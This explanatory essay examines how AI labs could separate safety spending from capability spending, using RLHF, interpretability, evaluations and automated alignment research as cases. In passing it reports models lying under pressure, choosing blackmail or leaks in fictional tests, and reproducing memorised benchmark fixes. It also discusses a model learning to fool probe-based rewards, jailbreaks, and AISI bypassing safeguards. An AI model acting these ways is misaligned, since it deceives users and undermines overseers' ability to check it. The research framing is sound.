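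The drop in performance varied a lot between models. SafeChain lowered the science test score of a model based on DeepSeek's R1 by only one point and reduced its harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. It lowered another model's score by eight points without making that model any safer.

A careful lab would probably not see the same losses. Training a model five times over on 1,000 refusals that all contain the same short thought is a crude method, and one of the three tests has only 30 questions. SafeChain had reported that its data improved reasoning on some tests, which Huang and colleagues could not confirm. The experiment shows that safety training can badly damage reasoning, but not that it necessarily does.

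*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "inevitably" causes. This definition rules out a negative tax, a possibility that should be tested by experiment. The survey does cite evidence for a positive tax, including a study in which RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. In that study, merging models reduced the loss more than the other remedies did, but didn't eliminate it.

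Researchers have since tried to lower the tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several attempts, such as taking safety examples from an existing reasoning model's output or freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) measures the tax as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training, and counts it as zero if performance stays the same or improves. Its method first teaches the model to reason about safety, then trains it on moderately difficult examples with rewards that can be checked.

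At least one recent study found the opposite effect. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) trains models to keep both their reasoning and their answers safe, because a model can reason through a harmful plan and then give a harmless answer. Scores on all four general reasoning tests improved when the training included an objective that discourages responses with unsafe reasoning or an unsafe answer. But this compares the same safety training with and without that objective, so the complete method could still reduce performance somewhat compared with no safety training.

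A spending share would miss nearly all of this. Huang and colleagues' short-refusal training took ten minutes on eight chips, or about 1.3 chip-hours, and SafeChain took about two. A company whose model lost 31 points of reasoning accuracy would presumably lose customers, which could cost it far more than the chips. But its accounts would record only what it paid for the chip-hours and the data.

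### The dispute over RLHF and commercial AI

Paul Christiano, the 2017 paper's first author, defended his work in a 2023 post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers need to make basic methods work before they can make much progress on harder problems, such as supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily judge. Several more ambitious proposals use the same components. He didn't think all RLHF research was automatically safety research, and said each project should address a real failure.

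Critics were more worried about RLHF's commercial benefits. Christiano replied that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line". He thought that imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it was worth enough to them. He also thought that holding it back would lead people to underestimate AI for longer, and that progress would then be faster and more abrupt when they caught up.

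Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, found this hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI had launched the chatbot in late 2022, and by January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Habryka thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that the effect was equivalent to about $10bn of extra investment in AI.

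Christiano instead thought ChatGPT had made an impact because anyone could use it easily, OpenAI had designed it for conversation, and the public hadn't noticed how much the underlying models had improved. He expected that a chatbot trained to imitate good conversations would have had much the same effect.

The evidence in the discussion doesn't settle this. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate highly rated answers and its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference, though other commenters noted that the two models might also have been trained on different data. Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which seemed to have been built without RLHF and behaved so badly that he called it "economically unviable". Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply done the imitation training poorly.

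Their disagreement narrowed when Habryka explained that his $10bn was part of a total of $200–500bn, and Christiano said he could probably accept it. Christiano guessed that the ChatGPT release had brought forward AI that matches human abilities by one to four weeks, and Habryka guessed eight to sixteen. Both rough guesses cover the whole release, not RLHF alone. Christiano guessed that his own work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 had sped things up by a few days.

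Another commenter argued that Christiano's work either made no difference, because companies would have developed RLHF anyway, or did harm by advancing capability. Christiano answered that it matters when and how people do something, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This seems right, since the commenter's argument would count against almost any useful research.

But Christiano's main defence makes it harder to count RLHF as safety spending. If companies would have paid for it anyway, his research did little to speed up AI, but the incremental cost of its safety benefit was also close to zero. If Habryka is right, RLHF contributed a lot to capability. On either view, a lab would have a weak case for classifying its whole RLHF budget as safety.

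A definition based on purpose could reasonably count the 2017 research as safety research and the 2022 work mostly as product development, even though the method had changed little. In 2017 nobody was selling chatbots like ChatGPT, and the researchers had a safety problem in mind. By 2022 OpenAI had paying customers whose requests determined much of the training data.

### Costs that labs can still separate

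By 2023, both GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude were trained partly with RLHF, and human preferences still played a part in training later reasoning models. According to Huang and colleagues, DeepSeek first trained R1 to reason, then added a second stage of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's report says this stage was meant to improve "helpfulness and harmlessness while simultaneously refining its reasoning capabilities", so it had at least three purposes. R1 dates from January 2025, and labs' methods may have changed since. The rule for classifying mixed work that was used to produce Anthropic's 6% figure would probably count much of such a stage as capability.

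The data is easier to divide between safety and helpfulness than the training is. Bai and colleagues kept red-teaming comparisons separate from helpfulness comparisons, so safety's share of each round of data collection can be calculated.

| Round of data collection | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons | Red-teaming share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 44,000 | 42,000 | 49% |
| Second | 52,000 | 2,000 | 4% |
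| Third | 22,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 118,000 | 44,000 | 27% |

If every comparison cost the same, red-teaming would account for 27% of the labelling bill. An auditor who looked only at the third round would find no safety spending, even though the final model had also learned from the earlier data.

A lab could also list the cost of writing refusal examples and the compute for any training stage that uses only safety data. If it mixes those examples into a larger stage like DeepSeek's, it can still report their cost, but it has to choose a rule for dividing the compute.

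Even this separate spending doesn't go only to safety. Habryka thought the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was their tendency to say controversial things, and a company has good commercial reasons to fix that. An outsider can see from a red-teaming budget what the company spent on finding and reducing harmful answers, but some of that money would have been worth spending just to protect the product.

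## Interpretability research

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside trained models, usually ones that someone else trained. Most of this work has its own staff and computing bill, so a lab can say fairly precisely what it cost. Working out who will use the findings is harder, because a discovery about how models work can also help people build more capable ones.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

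A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can record all these numbers, but a single number means little by itself because it typically responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts the activations into a form that is easier for people to read.

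It converts a list of activations, x, into a much longer list, z, in which most entries are zero. The entries of z are called features. It then tries to rebuild x from z. In a common version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ|zᵢ|

Here x̂ is the rebuilt list, so the first term measures the error. The second term penalises using many features, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If λ is 0.1, three features with a strength of 2 each might rebuild x with an error of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.6, for a total of 1.1. Twenty features with a strength of 1 each might reduce the error to 0.1, but the penalty would be 2, for a total of 2.1. Training therefore favours the version with three features.

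Researchers label each feature by looking at the text that activates it. They can then change the feature and see whether the model's output changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes how a monitor could use these features when someone has tricked a model into explaining how to make a bomb. If features for explosives activate features for potassium nitrate, and these influence the next word, the monitor would stop the answer and alert a human reviewer.

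The main appeal of interpretability research for safety is that it could reveal any deceptive reasoning that doesn't show in a model's answers, which are all that ordinary tests can examine. Barez and colleagues also list uses such as finding hidden backdoors, removing false knowledge, and checking whether a model's explanation of a decision matches what it computed.

The tools are still a long way from doing this reliably. If researchers examine 30% of a model's computation and find no deception, it could still be in the other 70%. Even small networks have been hard to explain. Barez and colleagues describe two successive explanations of networks trained on one type of algebra problem, both of which later researchers found incomplete. A large interpretability budget is therefore better evidence that a lab is trying to understand its models than that the models are safe.

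### Induction heads

The clearest path from interpretability research to more capable models began with a discovery about transformers, the design behind most language models. Their attention mechanism lets a model look back at every earlier token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied a circuit made of two attention heads, or separate units of attention, in different layers. The first head gives each token information about the one before it. The second, the induction head, finds an earlier place where the current token appeared and copies what came next. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely.

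Researchers at Anthropic identified induction heads by testing models on repeated sequences of random tokens, which the models couldn't have memorised. To count as an induction head, an attention head had to attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and make the model more likely to predict it. They argued that these heads might account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to predict text better as it reads more of it.

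In a study of 34 transformers, those with more than one layer developed induction heads at the same point in training as a sudden improvement in in-context learning. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning, but for large models the evidence was only correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the removal test to somewhat larger models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. Without induction heads, these models did no better than chance at predicting artificial sequences, while removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

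Olsson and colleagues wanted to understand models so they could fix current safety problems and anticipate later ones. But if induction heads account for much of a transformer's in-context learning, anyone designing a replacement for attention also learns what the replacement must be able to do.

### What H3 and Hyena took from the discovery

Designers want to replace attention because the computation it requires roughly quadruples when the text doubles in length. State space models need less computation for long texts, but they used to predict language much worse. Nine months after the Anthropic paper, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two artificial tasks to investigate why in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*. In one, a model had to recall the token that followed a special marker. In the other, associative recall, it had to remember several key-value pairs and return the value for a given key. The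 researchers credited Olsson and colleagues with the argument that such tasks account for most in-context learning.

Two existing state space models, S4D and Gated State Spaces, did badly. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models struggled to remember what followed an event and to compare tokens across a text, so they designed a new layer, H3, to do both. In the table, perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better.

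| Design | Induction head task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

H3 closed most of the gap with the transformer. A hybrid of H3 and two attention layers outperformed the transformer, with a perplexity of 19.6. However, a hybrid of Gated State Spaces and two attention layers reached 19.8, so nearly all of the hybrid's advantage was available without H3.

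Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) acknowledged the connection even more directly in *Hyena Hierarchy*. They used tasks "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability" to work out which properties of attention a design using less compute would need. Their design, Hyena, matched a transformer with 20% less training compute at 335 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. *Mamba* (2023), which presents another alternative to attention, also includes results on an induction head task and reports that the model generates text five times as fast as a similar-sized transformer.

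These papers show that the discovery influenced later designs, but they probably overstate how much designers needed it. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) traces associative recall to research from 1969, long before anyone studied the circuits of language models. Designers looking for a simple memory test could have found one without Anthropic's help.

Arora and colleagues also found that the tests were too easy. On real text, a transformer with 70 million parameters recalled earlier information better than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion. The artificial tests used a small vocabulary and required one recall per sequence, whereas ordinary writing requires many recalls at varying distances. The researchers wrote a harder test, multi-query associative recall, and used what they learned to build hybrids that closed 97.4% of the gap with attention. Most of that later progress came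 from studying where the new designs failed.

Researchers have kept using the tests for longer than the first designs. *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024) includes several kinds of recall in a set of small tasks for comparing designs, and *MDN* (2026) and *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) use the multi-query version. A safety-motivated discovery has helped shape a line of capability research for nearly four years, though nobody seems to have measured how much it sped up the development of any design.

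### The argument over publishing

Hyena soon came up in a dispute about whether researchers should publish this sort of work. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) argued that there was no general answer and that researchers should compare how much a result helps alignment with how much it could help capability. A basic insight into how networks compute is the riskiest kind of result, because it could lead to new architectures. Tools for detecting something inside a model carry less risk, and another example of a familiar circuit carries very little.

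They recommended showing the riskier work to a few trusted people first. Publication is hard to reverse, and a small number of findings probably cause most of the good and most of the harm. Five harmless papers would therefore be weak evidence that a sixth was harmless if it contained a major discovery. By these criteria, the work on induction heads should have raised concern, since it was a basic insight into how transformers learn from context.

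Hobbhahn and Chan knew of only two capability papers that had taken the induction heads work as a core motivation, and both papers' authors had confirmed this. They thought interpretability had otherwise produced very few capability gains, but suspected this was because the tools were still poor. Better tools would probably help both alignment and capability.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post called this "all one tech tree" and compared it to quantum mechanics, which doesn't divide neatly into a branch for bombs and a branch for reactors. If that is right, the lack of spillovers so far is not very reassuring, because it also suggests that interpretability hasn't yet done much for safety. The researcher Stephen Casper disagreed, at least about existing methods, and said that making a model more interpretable usually makes it less capable.

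James Payor, another commenter, admired Anthropic's research on transformer circuits but thought publishing it had probably done harm, and gave Hyena as an example of what it had inspired. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replied that publishing could also draw many researchers into useful safety work. Nate Soares, who has long worked on AI alignment, wanted a large community whose members shared results only with each other. The strongest argument against secrecy in the thread was that tools improve when thousands of people use them. On this view, having capability arrive six months earlier would be worth it if everyone could then look inside their models.

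Much of the field has since published openly. Barez and colleagues, who come from more than a dozen institutions, released code so readers could reproduce important results. Their table of the field's risks covers false confidence, tools that fail in use, attackers and the diversion of resources from other safety work, but not capability spillover. They call for access controls, however, because someone could use methods for editing a model's knowledge to insert misinformation. Labs may still be keeping their most useful findings private, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

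### Using interpretability to train models

In 2023 people mostly worried that interpretability would inspire better designs. Researchers have since started using it directly in training. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried this on hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. Checking such statements normally takes a large model with web search, which is too expensive to run millions of times.

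The researchers, at the interpretability company Goodfire, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro check a limited set of claims by Gemma 3, a smaller open model. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict Gemini's verdicts. Some probes flagged doubtful claims, and others scored the model's attempts to retract or correct them. Those scores became part of the reward for further training. Scoring an attempt with probes cost about a ninetieth as much as using the large model.

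The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations and did about as well as before on standard tests. Most of the reduction came from monitoring and corrections that ran while the model wrote, and only 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. The original model produced roughly 31% fewer hallucinations with the same monitor and no extra training.

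This is a spillover because a more accurate model is a better product, although the experiment didn't show that the model became better at reasoning or anything else. Using probes could also make a safety budget look smaller, since a lab that switched to them would report less safety spending for much the same work. If scoring a training run with the large model cost $900,000, probes would cost about $10,000, plus the cost of the original examples.

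Other projects apply interpretability elsewhere in training. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses it to study training data and shape what a model learns from that data. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) puts a sparse autoencoder inside the kind of reward model used for RLHF, so that developers can trace a score to particular features. They might then be able to tell whether an answer scored well because it was harmless or because it was well written, but they still wouldn't know how much of the training run's cost to count as safety spending.

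The main objection is that training a model against a tool may make the tool unreliable. Nanda thought in 2023 that combining interpretability with RLHF could easily help both safety and capability, but that it might also make failures harder to see. A model rewarded when a probe rates it as honest could learn to get that rating without being honest. To guard against this, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a fixed copy of the original model, whose activations the trained model can't alter. The trained model could still learn to write text that misleads the probe. If it did, the lab would have a somewhat better product but would be less able to check it.

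### A clear cost with an unknown user

The documented spillovers are real but few. The architecture papers mostly tested small models, and the Goodfire experiment concerned one kind of error in one model. There is much less evidence for the larger fear that understanding how models work will lead to a sudden jump in capability. The scarcity of evidence doesn't rule out such a jump, because companies have little reason to announce that their interpretability team helped them train a better model.

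With RLHF, the same training run makes a model safer and more useful, so its cost is hard to divide between safety and capability. Spending on the induction heads research would have been much easier to classify. Anthropic paid its own researchers to study models for a stated safety purpose, and the later architecture teams, mostly at universities, paid for their own work. When Anthropic spent the money, nobody could have known how much of the benefit would go to capability.

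Suppose the lab with the $1,000m research budget spends $10m of its $30m of pure safety money on interpretability and publishes a finding that lets a competitor train an equally good model with 20% less compute. If the competitor's training bill was $500m, it saves $100m, ten times what the research cost. The first lab's safety share is still 3%. Under a rule that counts anything that improves capability as capability research, the share should fall to 2%, but the lab would have to revise its accounts after the competitor discovered the saving, which the lab might never hear about.

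A rule based on purpose avoids this problem, and Anthropic counts interpretability as safety in its compute figure. But a lab can have several purposes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that interpretability could help with decisions that the law requires companies to explain, and with understanding the patterns that AI finds in DNA and proteins. One commenter on the 2023 post thought Anthropic's interpretability team was probably under substantial pressure to help with capability, while another expected the team to choose its research almost entirely by itself. An auditor could get some evidence on this by checking who inside the company uses the team's tools.

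The cost of interpretability will also become harder to separate if labs adopt methods like Goodfire's. When a team trains a sparse autoencoder to study a finished model, the cost is separate from that of training the model. Once the team's probes supply the reward for the next model, part of the interpretability cost is included in the training run, and the lab again has to choose a rule for dividing the run's cost.

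## Safety tests and their overlap with capability

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. It usually has its own budget, so its cost is about as easy to record as that of interpretability research. But a test for dangerous abilities often measures abilities that customers want. A lab worried about a model writing software without supervision will run much the same test as a lab that wants to sell a programming assistant.

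### A coding test built to track risk

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents a coding test as part of the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking catastrophic risks from its models. A model's ability to complete software engineering tasks on its own was a key component of the "Medium" level in the framework's autonomy risk category. SWE-bench Verified was one of several tests OpenAI used to track that level.

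The test is a corrected version of SWE-bench, which researchers released in 2023. Each problem comes from a real issue reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the project's code and has to write a fix. The fix must pass two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. One set fails on the original code and passes if the fix works, and the other checks that the fix hasn't broken anything else.

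OpenAI was concerned that SWE-bench made models look less capable than they were, which could lead a lab to miss a dangerous ability. One problem could be solved only by producing a warning with exact wording that wasn't in the problem description. OpenAI had 93 developers review 1,699 problems, with three reviews of each, and dropped every problem in which any reviewer found a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of them, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original. Scores rose even among problems of similar difficulty, so the increase didn't come only from removing harder problems.

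OpenAI reported SWE-bench Verified scores of 41.3% for o1-preview and 40.9% for o1 in the models' system card, a document about their safety. But the test also became "a standard metric reported in frontier model releases", according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). A higher score was a reason for caution under the Preparedness Framework and also a selling point to programmers.

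### Why OpenAI dropped the test

OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February 2026, after the best result rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. It had audited 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need, such as a particular function name. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the problem description didn't mention.

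Those 82 problems make up about 16% of the full set. If solving them requires inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%, only about 3 points above 80.9%.

Some models knew details of the test in advance. The problems and their solutions are public, and OpenAI warned in 2024 that models had probably seen them in training. In 2026 it used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning drew on release notes for a later version of the software.

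Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the six-month gain in the best score. Earlier models may have benefited from memorization too, so this doesn't show that the gain was illusory. But OpenAI concluded that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real programming ability, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had found less contamination. A lab that kept running the old test could still record the cost as safety spending while learning little about risk.

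### How a test can raise capability

Developers can use test results to find what to fix, even though running a test doesn't change the model. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4 solved from 2.7% to 28.3% of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, depending on its scaffold. A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it do things like search files and run code. Programmers had therefore raised GPT-4's score tenfold without retraining it. They might have built better scaffolds anyway, but a shared test made it much easier to see which ones worked.

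The tasks can also become training environments. A SWE-bench problem includes a task, a working copy of the software and an automatic check of the solution, which is most of what reinforcement learning requires. A lab could collect thousands of similar problems from other projects and reward a model for passing the tests. This training would probably make the model a better programmer, whereas memorising the 500 published answers would mainly raise its score.

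Other tests do much less for capability. Few customers will pay more for a model because it refuses to help make a biological weapon, and a lab that improves its score on such a test may not improve the product. An outside evaluator can also limit the spillover by keeping its tasks private and giving the developer only an overall score, which doesn't show what to fix. But outsiders can't check private tasks for flaws like the ones OpenAI found.

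Building SWE-bench Verified probably cost little. The developers made about 5,100 reviews, which would come to about $255,000 if each took half an hour at $100 an hour. A rule based on purpose would count this as safety spending, while the strict rule that Larsen and Dean propose would count it as capability spending if the test helped anyone build better coding models. Running the test is harder to classify, because one run can supply a figure for both the system card and the product launch, and the lab has to decide which budget pays for it.

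METR, a non-profit organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, has a measure with the same double use. Its time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and k is 1, the model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

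A model that can work alone for longer could do more damage before anyone notices. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists "Long-range Autonomy" among abilities that could pose risks of severe harm but don't yet meet its criteria for full tracking. A company also needs a longer time horizon to sell an AI agent that can do a day's work. The time horizon probably helps developers less than SWE-bench does, because they can't tell from a single number which mistakes to fix, but labs can still compete on it.

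### Measuring the overlap

SWE-bench Verified was openly a test of ability. Other tests are described as measuring properties such as truthfulness or ethics, so a lab can present a higher score as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues checked how closely scores on these tests track general capability, because if they track it closely, a lab could present capability gains as safety gains, a practice called safetywashing.

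They first gave each model a capability score based on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put the results on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. This combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation among 26 chat models, which had been trained to follow instructions or hold conversations, and 78.3% among 27 base models, which had not. The chat models' scores ranged from −7.56 for a small Qwen model to 4.85 for a large Mistral model.

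The researchers then compared each model's capability score with its result on each safety test, with higher results always meaning safer. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings. With no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models have the same order on both measures except that two neighbours swap places, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 90%. Identical rankings give 100%, and opposite rankings give −100%.

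Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, their capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. These are some of their results for chat models.

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
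| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 28.5% |
| RuLES Red Team | Keeps to rules when users try to trick it | 16.1% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to bypass its safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids seeking power in text-based games | −46.1% |
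| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

"Safetywashing" concluded that around half of the safety tests largely tracked general capability. The table includes QuALITY because researchers use it to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

The scoring rule can affect a safety test's overlap with capability as much as the subject does. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. A direct measure of calibration had a correlation of only 20.1% with accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, but the Brier score, another common measure, had a correlation of 95.5%. Suppose one model gives every answer with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, and another gives every answer with 60% confidence and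 is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the Brier score also includes a term for accuracy, which is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first model and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the second. Lower is better, so the first model gets a better score only because it is right more often.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a similar problem with R-Judge, which asks models to spot unsafe behaviour in records of what AI agents did. Among 20 models, the score's correlation with MMLU was 71% when it covered both safe and unsafe records, but 16% when it covered only how often models recognised safe ones. A program that labelled every record "unsafe" would get a headline score of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

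### A definition based on separability

To apply their separability requirement for safety research, Ren and colleagues want anyone who publishes a new safety test to report its correlation with capability and, where possible, design the test to keep that correlation low. They also say developers should not cite a higher score on a test that tracks capability as evidence of better safety.

"Safetywashing" cautions against relying on argument to identify which safety goals are separable from capability. Resistance to jailbreaks and accuracy on deliberately tricky language questions both come under "adversarial robustness", and similar arguments support working on both. But scores on ANLI, a test made of such questions, had a correlation of 81.5% with capability, while scores on the jailbreak tests had negative correlations.

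Ren and colleagues also doubt that instructions for using a test properly will prevent misuse. The creators of BBQ, a test of social bias, included questions with clear answers only as a comparison for its ambiguous ones, but Ren and colleagues say Google DeepMind reported results on the clear questions as a safety measure. The correlation with capability was 76.8% for the clear questions and −37.3% for the ambiguous ones.

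If the lab with the $1,000m research budget spent $20m of its $30m pure safety budget trying to raise scores on tests like TruthfulQA, that $20m would no longer count under the proposal, and the lab's safety share would fall from 3% to 1%. The share could also change later even if the work stayed the same. Ren and colleagues expect some safety problems to disappear as models improve and others to appear or get worse, and they want researchers to keep moving to the problems that remain.

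Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation with capability isn't enough to make a safety test useful. A test that gave random scores would have a correlation close to zero. A strongly negative correlation can also be misleading. WMDP is a knowledge test with the score reversed, so a lab could do better on it by training a less capable model. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that safety tests involve a judgement about potential harm, so GPT-5 may rate worse than GPT-2 because it can produce harmful material that GPT-2 can't. That is a reasonable way to rate risk, but we can learn little from it about how much safety work went into either model.

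### What a correlation across models cannot show

A correlation across models doesn't show what caused a particular improvement. Companies that train larger models may also do more safety training, so safety and capability could rise together even if size alone did not improve safety.

Comparing a model before and after safety training is a better way to test whether the training caused a higher score. For example, the largest InstructGPT model scored higher on TruthfulQA than GPT-3, and because the two models were the same size, the gain must have come from InstructGPT's training. So a safety project can deserve credit for raising a score even on a test where scores correlate closely with capability across models.

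Ren and colleagues accept that a study can hold the model constant, but say researchers tend to stop doing so once a test becomes popular. This is a good reason to distrust a company that advertises its TruthfulQA score, but a weaker reason to reclassify the budget of a team that did hold the model constant.

The correlations also depend on which models are in the sample. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, the correlation was 30.8% for base models and −37.3% for chat models. With 26 independent models, a correlation of 28.5% could reflect a true value from about −10% to 60%, and TruthfulQA's 81.2% could reflect one from about 60% to 90%. The models weren't independent, however, since eight of the 26 came from the Qwen family. The high correlations are therefore fairly convincing, but some of the low ones could be moderate.

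Wang and colleagues found that correlations can be unstable in small samples of models. Among seven models, those that were better at recognising safe records on R-Judge seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks, with a correlation of −64% between the two safety scores. Among 18 models, the correlation was 2%. They also tested whether models would blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios. More capable models did worse among the first 21 tested, with a correlation of −44%, but only slightly worse among 40, with a correlation of −16%. The change between those two correlations could itself be due to chance.

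The proposal could also lead researchers to neglect problems that larger models only partly solve. If a better model cuts the rate of harmful mistakes from 10% to 2%, but people use it for 10 million tasks instead of 1 million, the number of harmful mistakes doubles from 100,000 to 200,000. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers have limited time and should spend it on problems that will persist. That makes sense if the better model is coming soon and people can wait for it before relying on AI for anything important, but it makes less sense for a hospital that already uses the current model.

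### Newer evidence

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) followed up the Safetywashing paper with *The MASK Benchmark*, which measures honesty separately from accuracy. They gave each model a reason to say something false, such as a request to write a misleading press statement, then asked neutrally about the same facts to find out what it believed. If its statement under pressure contradicted that belief, they counted it as a lie. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy but −59.9% with honesty.

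This supports the earlier suspicion that a test like TruthfulQA is a poor measure of honesty. But larger models may not be as dishonest as the −59.9% suggests, because a model with no consistent belief can't be counted as lying. Suppose a small model has a clear belief on half the questions and lies on 60% of those, while a large one has a clear belief on 90% and lies on half of those. The small model lies on 30% of all questions and the large one on 45%, even though the large one lies less often when it has a clear belief.

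Other recent results suggest, with varying strength, that more capable models aren't reliably safer. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that the most capable models often had lower safety scores on questions about biological hazards. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites preliminary evidence from several tests that more capable models can be easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that more capable models don't necessarily have better safeguards, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI had found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested.

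*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests how models apply human rights to people's lives, and it includes much newer models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability but only 0.11 points higher on avoiding harm. These results cover only a few models on one test, but they suggest that the gap between capability and safety hasn't closed since 2024.

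Safety scores also seem to depend on the developer. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar scores on knowledge tests could differ widely in safety. Among the more capable models, the share of decisions in which a model avoided blackmail or leaking ranged from 1% to 100%. After adjusting for capability, they found substantial differences between developers on both this test and a jailbreak test. They had only a few models from each developer, though, and their knowledge tests may have missed other differences in ability. The developers may well have trained their models differently, but the scores aren't enough to tell how the training differed or how much any developer spent on safety.

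## AI systems that do safety research

Developers can also use AI models as researchers. A model that writes code, runs experiments and interprets the results can study either safety or capability. Building such a model would count as capability spending under almost any rule, yet it could eventually do more of a lab's safety research than the human staff.

### The plan to automate alignment research

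In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then. In the AXRP interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike, who co-led the team, gave mid-2027 as the deadline.

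OpenAI's reason was that RLHF may stop working once models are far more capable than the people who judge their answers. The team therefore planned to have other AI systems help judge the answers, and to automate the search for bad behaviour. It also planned to train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to test whether its methods would detect them.

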